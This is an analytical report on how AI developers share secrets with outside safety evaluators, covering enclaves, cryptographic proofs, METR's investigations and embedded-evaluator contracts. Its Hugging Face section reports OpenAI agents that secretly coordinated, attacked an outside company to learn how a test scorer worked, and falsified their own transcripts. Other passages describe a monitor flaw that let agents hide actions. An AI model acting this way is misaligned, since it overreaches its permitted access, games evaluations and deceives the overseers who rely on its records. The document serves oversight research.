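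Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave.) Most of the difference came from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. The compressed model also scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one. The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that it is equally capable, so an evaluator who tests a compressed copy might miss a dangerous ability.

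Google was the first developer to try an enclave with a secret model, in a voluntary trial it announced on 27 August 2026. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's questions tested for content that would be harmful in the local context. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the replies.

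In practice, the evaluators had to trust Google more than intended. Gemini's code uses some of Google's own operations, which don't appear in any public library. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. The guarantee depends on the cloud company not siding with either party, but Google was both the cloud company and the developer.

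Google's weights were at little risk because they never left Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues work for the organisations that took part in the trial, and their report contains no test scores or measured running times.

### How far this is from a frontier model

Although Google calls Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite "frontier class", it is a small, cheap model from 2025 that runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The one-terabyte model in the earlier example would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights.

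Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that enclaves did not yet work across several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer chips that also encrypt the links between GPUs, so this obstacle is shrinking. But OpenMined and its partners warned after the 2024 pilot that when a model is spread over many chips, the timing of messages between them might reveal something about the model.

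Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, put the loss of speed at under 5 per cent. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a larger loss on the same type of chip, where replies took about 21 per cent longer with a 7-billion-parameter model and 27 to 30 per cent longer with a 30-billion-parameter one. The Blackwell researchers say that better software and settings remove most of the slowdown on newer hardware. Even a 30 per cent slowdown would add only three hours to a ten-hour test, which is a weak reason to refuse it.

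Trask and colleagues say that the time people spend on legal agreements and code review now delays these tests more than computing does. The US standards agency NIST has started a collaboration with OpenMined to inform voluntary standards, which might eventually save each pair of organisations from starting from scratch.

A more basic gap is that all three trials only put questions to a model and scored its replies. A developer can already offer such black-box tests through an API without exposing its weights, so the enclave mainly helped the evaluators by hiding their questions. Developers would gain more from a white-box test, in which the evaluator's code reads the model's activations inside the enclave and only a score comes out. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors would suit this well because they need only one hidden layer and give a single verdict on each reply.

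### Other ways to hide a model

The simplest alternative is a restricted interface that the developer runs, such as the API for white-box work mentioned earlier. The evaluator writes an experiment and sends it to the developer's servers, which return only the measurements the developer allows. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls the fullest version of this "de facto white-box" access. For example, the evaluator could add a pattern to the model's activations to make it more cautious, then measure how its answers change.

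An interface of this kind hides the weights and any internals that the developer doesn't make available. The developer can still see everything the evaluator submits, including the questions and the experiment. The evaluator also has to trust that the developer ran the experiment on the right model and returned the actual results.

An isolated machine on the developer's premises, like the one OpenAI provided for the copyright plaintiffs, gives the evaluator more freedom. The evaluator can examine everything on it and change direction as findings come in, but can't remove copies. Because the developer owns the machine, the evaluator's questions may not stay secret unless the evaluator can wipe it afterwards.

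Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation but call it unfeasible for now, because states may see foreign inspectors as spies and no international body exists to send them. These are obstacles to cross-border inspections but barely affect an evaluator the developer has invited. Cost is a more general problem. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need technical systems that can handle many reviews, and secure rooms are poorly suited to that.

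The third alternative is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, such as a hash of its weights. With each answer it sends a zero-knowledge proof, a small file that lets a checker confirm that the committed weights produced the answer without seeing the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims that its method can handle the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, and that the size of the proofs and the time needed to check them stay the same however large the model is.

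Checking a proof is quick, but the developer needs much longer to produce it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving one run of the model took 388 seconds and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. At that rate, proving the answers in a 3,000-query audit one after another would take 13 days, and the programme of 200,000 exchanges described earlier would take about two and a half years. Proofs for a frontier model would presumably take far longer.

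*NanoZK* (2026) speeds this up by splitting the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it at once. The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes only milliseconds, but each proof reveals some of the model's activations and weights to the checker. A developer would have to limit how many proofs it issued, or the checker might collect much of the model over time.

A proof stops a developer from secretly swapping models, but it doesn't hide the evaluator's questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them to make the proof. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, could in theory hide the questions, but Tlaie and Farrell judge it far from ready for modern language models.

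### Where enclaves fall short

Researchers published hardware attacks in 2025 that weakened some of the guarantees of existing enclaves. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws, and users can then reject chips that haven't been updated, but a fix doesn't help if the weights have already been stolen. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the two sides could run the same test on several makes of chip. This would make the result harder to fake, because each side could rely on whichever chip it trusts, but it would also make the weights easier to steal, because a thief would need to break only one of the chips.

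Even a perfect enclave protects only what goes in, so the results it releases can still reveal details of the model. If the agreed result includes complete lists of token scores, the evaluator can use Carlini and colleagues' method to calculate the model's width. Schnabl and colleagues avoid most of this leakage by releasing a single overall figure for each test, which reveals very little to a thief. But a single figure isn't much use to an evaluator, who might learn that 2.4 per cent of replies were toxic but not which questions caused them or how bad the replies were.

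Tlaie and Farrell also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can work out the underlying data from them. The noise also makes the results less precise. In the Cambridge trial, the toxicity rate was 2.4 per cent for the compressed model and 2.6 per cent for the uncompressed one, a difference that noise of half a percentage point would hide.

An enclave also suits a test planned in advance much better than an open-ended investigation, because both sides must approve each new piece of code. In the 2024 pilot, people spent nearly 27 minutes on one approval for a trivial model. At that rate, an investigator who revised the code 20 times would need nearly nine hours of joint meetings. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties must be online at the same time.

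The two sides could reduce the burden by approving a program that lets the evaluator ask the model anything, up to a fixed number of questions. But if the evaluator noticed something odd and wanted to look at a different layer, it would probably have to write new code and get it approved.

An enclave is less help with the records and staff interviews that deeper audits require. An evaluator could use one to count how many training documents discuss a dangerous topic without reading the whole collection, but would still have to ask an engineer why the company postponed a safety test. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary would protect the secret better, but whoever controlled the AI system would influence what the auditors learned.

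### Which objections an enclave answers

Enclaves deal best with the theft of weights, and RUSI's task force recommended them for that purpose. In principle, an evaluator could study every layer of a model inside an enclave without being able to copy it. If the developer doubts the hardware, it can run the enclave in its own data centre, where a chip flaw would expose the weights to few people who don't already have access. The evaluator would then bear most of the remaining risk, as AVERI did. The objection about theft still has some merit for the largest models until somebody shows that an enclave can hold one.

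An enclave that releases only scores largely prevents distillation, because scores give a copier almost nothing to train on. But evaluators often need to read the model's replies, as AVERI's staff did, and those replies are as useful for training as any a customer could buy. Because the developer can't see the questions or the replies, it can't spot a copier in the usual way, by watching for suspicious requests. To compensate, it could require the approved code to limit the number of questions and the length of the replies, which it can check without seeing the questions.

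Secure enclaves leave the objection about leaks to rivals mostly unanswered. An enclave can hide the model's architecture and the code that runs it, but it can't protect what an evaluator learns from documents and staff. The developer can limit leaks of that information only by controlling what it shows the evaluator and what the evaluator may do afterwards.

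## What METR saw and what was redacted: the 2026 risk report and the Hugging Face investigation

Developers relied on controls of this kind twice in 2026, when they voluntarily let METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, see much of what they normally keep secret. METR worked directly with their models and records, and the developers protected themselves mainly by limiting what it could publish.

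### One report on four rivals

The first was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether the companies' internal AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company's work was progressing.

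METR then wrote a private report for each company, as well as the public report. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their feedback, but they had no right to approve the text.

This gave METR more freedom than some of its earlier agreements, which required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. The published version of its 2025 GPT-5 evaluation, for example, left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato, who listed these redactions in an online discussion, said none of them affected the conclusions or the tone.

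Any company in the pilot could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. If a fifth developer had joined, read an alarming private report about itself and withdrawn, the public report would have looked the same. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't assume that the four named companies are typical of the industry. The option to withdraw also gave those four some leverage over what METR wrote about them.

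METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it concedes was subjective. It removed some details that supported its main claims and did not mark the gaps.

METR also held back to protect its relationships with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but avoiding comparisons does more harm, because a regulator with few inspectors would want to know which company to visit first. A safety ranking might embarrass the lowest-ranked company, but it needn't reveal how any company trains its models.

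The exercise was a hard test of whether evaluators can keep secrets, because METR held confidential information from four competitors at once. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model and who developed it, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules limit how many people know a secret, but those people will still remember what they learned.

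But METR has less reason than a consultancy to use what it remembers. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, although it accepts free access to models. No leak from the pilot appears to have been reported. METR lists a second risk assessment exercise for August to October 2026.

### How two days at OpenAI became six

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

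OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains why they instead spent six days there over three visits.

| Visit | Records available | What the investigators could tell |
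|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more; 1.2 million message-board entries, which arrived late on the last day | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and entries | The main kinds of message; that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | How the agents' joint projects developed; that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

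The investigators found the gap by trying to trace a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then collected a fuller set of transcripts by running a simple search for agents that had used the message board. With these, the investigators traced 93 messages in a new sample of 100 to the exact action that produced them, and linked another six to an agent.

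After the first visit, the investigators offered to work with the records they already had, as long as they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted because assembling complete records would have taken much longer. A report based only on those records would have left out one of the most important findings, which the investigators made on the third visit. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had misrepresented which command they ran or changed the recorded result. These cases were small tests, but they show that even an unredacted transcript may not be accurate.

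OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages and the independent one was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims.

### What OpenAI redacted

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. They tried to agree on wording that would tell readers where something was missing. METR says that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also says it changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

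The private report contained over 100 extracts from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. They replaced one agent's reaction to a successful test with "[Excitement]", which could stand for one word or a whole paragraph. They left out an extract about whether an agent thought its falsified record would fool the scorer, because it wasn't among the 30 they had chosen and they weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it.

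The limit of 30 does little to prevent distillation, because 70 more short extracts would be almost useless for training. An extract might reveal something about how OpenAI trained the model, but OpenAI could have objected to that extract instead of setting a quota.

OpenAI also removed parts of some agents' names and figures on the length of the transcripts. In several quotations, an agent's remaining budget appears only as "small" or "very large". These details may well reveal something about how OpenAI runs its agents, and a reader can follow the attack without them.

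Other redactions concerned the containers, the isolated computing environments in which the agents worked. The containers sometimes reset and wiped an agent's recent records, so the investigators estimated how much activity had been lost. They calculated 7.5 per cent, decided this was too high, and settled on 3 to 4 per cent. OpenAI redacted their reasons for the lower figure, so readers can't check a correction that roughly halves the estimate. Readers can, however, compare the result with the investigators' attempt to find out who wrote the messages, which pointed to a similar loss.

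The most serious redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model involved, an internal research model it did not intend to release. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. The investigators could not pursue this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

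That exclusion makes METR's assurance about the redactions less comforting. METR's conclusions are about what the agents did and how they reasoned, so OpenAI could remove information about training without affecting them. But someone who wants to know whether OpenAI's next model will behave the same way needs that information. Protecting trade secrets is a plausible reason not to publish it, but a weaker reason to stop the investigators from studying the question in confidence. METR doesn't say whether OpenAI excluded the question for that reason or just to keep the work short.

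### How far readers can trust the findings

The agreement excluded much besides training. OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, so the report does not cover agents' use of similar message boards since May or how they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's own investigation, its safeguards, or its plans to prevent another attack.

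According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already said that a full investigation of such an incident would need to include running the models involved to reproduce the behaviour, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth and eventually got nearly complete transcripts, but they couldn't run the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the attack and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

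Lack of time also affected the quality of the work. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and say they can't rule out that it misled them. Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study". Because the records stayed at OpenAI, the investigators couldn't return to them while writing. They describe one agent that seemed about to sacrifice its task for an experiment, but they had left the premises by then and couldn't confirm that it did.

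METR also admits worrying that its report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and says this affected its judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its substantive claims, but it doesn't say which passages the worry affected, so it is hard to know how much to allow for this. Its praise for OpenAI's openness probably deserves more caution than its account of the attack, which is very unflattering to OpenAI.

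On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators for the report's limits. The reader wanted OpenAI to give investigators editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. If OpenAI refused, the reader favoured a law requiring both after serious incidents. Such a law would address the worry METR describes, because a developer couldn't respond to a harsh report by refusing the next investigation. Investigators would still need a rule about secrets, but someone other than the developer could decide what to redact.

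### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

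Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI cited their contact with outsiders. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she still had access to the inbox from earlier work because she couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

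The three researchers don't believe OpenAI fired them for the reasons it gave. Korbak's post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), says that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". The three researchers' open letter says they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. It also says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

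OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it remained committed to outside evaluation and agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

The public evidence can't settle who is right. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* points out that early reports didn't identify the information or the outside group that received it. If OpenAI is right, the case shows that a developer's staff may tell outsiders more than the company has authorised, a risk that an evaluator's own security can't remove. A written record of what each contact person may share would help the company enforce its rules and protect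 employees whose job is to answer an evaluator's questions.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make future investigations harder. The Hugging Face investigators found it very helpful to speak with researchers who were forthcoming. An employee who isn't sure which answers could get them fired will probably say less.

### Whether the access harmed the developers

There appears to be no report that anything METR or Redwood saw in either exercise reached a rival, or that thieves used their access to get into a developer's systems. OpenAI's public statements about the three researchers make no such claim, though a leaked research idea would be hard to trace.

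The visible burden on OpenAI was modest. Its staff spent time on the investigation during a busy period, and it provided API credits, of which the investigators estimate they used about $400,000. The findings were embarrassing, but trade secret law doesn't protect a company from embarrassment. OpenAI also benefited from the outside assessment, which its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says informed the company's own analysis. In November, OpenAI announced that METR would return as one of its four assessors, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought METR had given its secrets to a competitor.

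## Contracts for evaluators embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic

The Hugging Face investigators negotiated their terms with OpenAI in the weeks after an emergency. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Reuters quotes him as saying that the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

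Both pledges were voluntary and left secrecy to whoever drafted the contracts. An evaluator with an employee's access will see training methods and unreleased models, and may need to describe some of them to explain a finding. On 22 September, OpenAI published principles for its assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI wanted assessors to control their findings and developers to protect sensitive information, which leaves open who decides what is sensitive.

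### What the companies asked for in private

On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Its sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said that both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

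Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's pledge. A new evaluator may well be more likely to reveal a secret by mistake, but Anthropic could check the draft for secrets. A right to approve the whole report also covers its conclusions, and gives a new evaluator a reason to soften its first report.

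OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

A developer that gives up the right to approve an evaluator's text may still be able to block its findings through a confidentiality clause. Reuters saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The effect of such a clause depends on how the contract defines "confidential". Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring system missed 40 of 100 planted violations. That figure wouldn't help a rival train a model. But if "confidential" covers everything the evaluator learned on the premises that isn't already public, the developer can block publication of the figure and every other new fact the evaluator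 learned there.

### Keeping know-how from a rival

Evaluators who follow the rules about publication could still take what they have learned to a rival. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed banning evaluators from working at two developers at once and having company employees watch embedded teams at work. OpenAI has since adopted protocols that add cooling-off periods.

OpenAI had already tried close supervision in a voluntary pilot from 21 July to 11 August, described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. The researchers could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Escorts accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They still found several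 new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor.

So escorts don't prevent useful technical work. But they do little to protect secrets if the evaluator is already using the developer's own computer, which can block copying and log every file the evaluator opens. During interviews, escorts seem more likely to suppress a finding than to protect a secret, because they hear the evaluator's questions and the employees' answers, and an engineer with doubts about a safety decision would probably be more careful about what to say in front of them.

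The ban on working at two developers at once is easier to defend because it addresses the feared leak directly and doesn't restrict what an evaluator may say about either company. However, its effect depends on whether it applies to a person or to a whole organisation. METR could not have produced its risk report on four rival developers if working with one had excluded it from the others. It has since made agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any ban in force presumably applies to individuals.

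Cooling-off periods extend the same protection after the evaluator leaves. At the pace of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, a secret method that halves the computing power needed gives a lead of roughly eight months. A six-month cooling-off period would cover most of that lead.

Few people can do this work, and a waiting period between developers leaves fewer of them available. If each evaluator spends four months at a developer and then waits six months before joining another, keeping six people at each of four developers would take 60 evaluators instead of 24. Evaluators could avoid the wait by staying with one developer, but they would have nothing to compare it with and might come to depend on its goodwill.

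### OpenAI's four agreements

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give the fullest accounts of the terms OpenAI agreed with its four assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes further terms from Apollo and OpenAI's descriptions of all four assessments. A dash in the table marks a term that remains unclear.

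| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, with six staff | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Question | Do models try to subvert human control, and would anyone notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How good are OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour? | What is going wrong inside models during training? |
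| What it may see | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant code, training data and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that one run | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Approval of the evaluator's staff | – | – | OpenAI reviews and approves each person | – |
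| Contact with employees | People OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | – | Researchers OpenAI has approved | – |
| Redactions OpenAI may request | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | – | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | – |
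| Results on internal-only models | – | – | May not publish them | – |
| Appeals | – | – | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a board committee | – |

OpenAI's general protocols also cover dispute resolution, conversations with employees and publication, so METR and Goodfire presumably have some version of these terms. Goodfire's role differs from the others'. It studies the internal workings of models, and OpenAI says the results are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. A developer has less reason to fight over the public report when the work is mainly for its own use.

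### What OpenAI can withhold

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo, but according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it agreed not to do so merely because the information might be unfavourable. This is a good rule, but Apollo will find it hard to enforce. Apollo can't judge a document it hasn't seen, and a record of a failed safety measure may be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive.

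Transluce has a more practical safeguard. It can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A list of refusals would rarely reveal a secret, because Transluce can describe a request, such as "records of safety tests that failed", without disclosing what the records contain. The list would also let readers notice if OpenAI refused everything on one subject.

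METR's agreement restricts what METR can study more than how it can study it. Within the chosen training run, METR sets its own priorities and can design new experiments as it learns more. But OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. Studying only one run exposes fewer secrets, but it prevents METR from discovering problems that appeared only in other runs. A broad survey would also take more of OpenAI's staff time, so secrecy may not be the only reason for the narrower scope.

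OpenAI's power to approve Transluce's staff looks like a genuine security measure, because it lets OpenAI screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, much as it would before hiring them. But OpenAI could misuse this power to exclude a well-informed critic. If OpenAI had to state which of these problems it had found, Transluce could contest the decision or send somebody else.

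### What employees can tell an evaluator

According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), employees who aren't on OpenAI's list for Apollo may still approach the assessors, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can also ask to speak to these employees.

A list has some security value because it lets OpenAI keep Apollo away from staff whose projects are unrelated to the assessment. It might also prevent disputes like the one over the three dismissed researchers.

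But the rule on unapproved employees also applies to anyone who wants to report a problem without telling management. OpenAI could, for example, let these employees talk to the evaluator privately about safety and rely on the redaction process to keep secrets out of the report. The evaluator's staff have already agreed to keep what they learn confidential, so these conversations would add little risk. The notification requirement mostly affects which problems the evaluator hears about.

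Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team switched off a monitor for two weeks because it was slowing down training. To publish this, Apollo must either find the gap in the monitoring records, if OpenAI has provided the right ones, or get OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refuses and the records are missing, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to something relevant, but not what the engineer said.

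The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be wrong and a casual remark shouldn't be published as fact. It does little to protect trade secrets, though, since OpenAI can already ask for their redaction however Apollo learned them. It also lets OpenAI keep a true and harmless statement out of a report by declining to confirm it. Apollo's right to disclose the refusal is therefore important, but readers still won't know whether the statement was false, secret or embarrassing. OpenAI could fix much of this by giving one of those reasons each time it declines, and admitting that a statement is true but secret would reveal very little.

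A request for attestation could also expose the source. If only three approved employees know about the monitor, OpenAI can easily guess which of them mentioned it. Apollo could reduce this risk by finding the evidence in the records first, but it would need wide access to them.

### What OpenAI can keep out of a report

The agreements let OpenAI "request" redactions, and both evaluators expect these requests to limit what they publish, although the word suggests that they could refuse. Transluce says the requests could prevent it from sharing the full evidence for its claims, and UA.News reports that OpenAI can restrict the evidence Apollo uses in public to support its conclusions.

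Removing evidence while leaving the conclusion is a reasonable compromise when the evidence really is secret. A reader can learn that training rewarded a model for deceiving its overseers without seeing the reward code. But the conclusion then rests on the evaluator's word, and OpenAI can dispute it knowing that the public can't check. Apollo's agreement does not allow OpenAI to remove the finding itself on the grounds that it is damaging.

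Both evaluators are allowed to tell readers when redactions matter, which is an improvement on the July pilot. In that pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact without their being able to disclose the redactions independently. They had good reasons to leave some things out. For example, they had found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions, and detailed instructions would have helped attackers. But telling readers that a passage is missing doesn't help an attacker or a rival, so banning it only makes a report look more complete than it is.

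OpenAI's request for time to fix problems fits the same case, because the delay protects users while a flaw is still open, whether or not the flaw is a trade secret. METR and Redwood published ten weeks after the pilot ended. By then, OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though neither group had verified the fixes. Without a fixed deadline, a developer that is slow to fix a flaw could postpone the report about it indefinitely.

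Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models restricts findings more than any other term in the table. Developers have a legitimate interest in hiding an unreleased model, since rivals could learn from its abilities what the developer will release and perhaps which methods work. But the ban covers every result, including those that reveal nothing about the model's abilities or design. Under Transluce's terms, METR could not have published its findings about the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because that model was also internal-only. Internal-only models can still do harm outside the company, and outsiders have no other way to test them.

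OpenAI could protect the same secret with a narrower rule. It could withhold the model's name, size and test scores and still let Transluce describe how it misbehaved. Or it could delay publication until the model's release, with a time limit for models it never releases.

Transluce will give all its findings, including those about internal-only models, unredacted to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, directly if necessary. The secrecy objection is very weak here because the report stays within OpenAI's own governance. The committee will have both the redacted and unredacted versions, so it can judge whether a redaction was justified. However, the public has to trust the committee to act on findings about internal-only models.

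### Anthropic's arrangements with Faculty and METR

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will lead the work. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic said that embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's". They could follow models through training, speak directly to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic also said that many details were still undecided, including how evaluators would report their findings.

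Faculty's publication rights are less clear than Transluce's. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, the policy it described to Reuters would let Anthropic approve Faculty's reports. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because evaluators are only useful if people trust their reports.

Anthropic's partnership with Accenture isn't exclusive, and Anthropic expects Accenture to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic evidently thinks that one firm can serve several rivals despite the risk of leaks, presumably with separate teams. That would make it hard for Anthropic to object to another evaluator just because that evaluator has other clients.

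An embedded evaluator that hopes for years of further paid work also has a reason to accept a doubtful redaction, even if its contract lets it object. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Transluce, by contrast, takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

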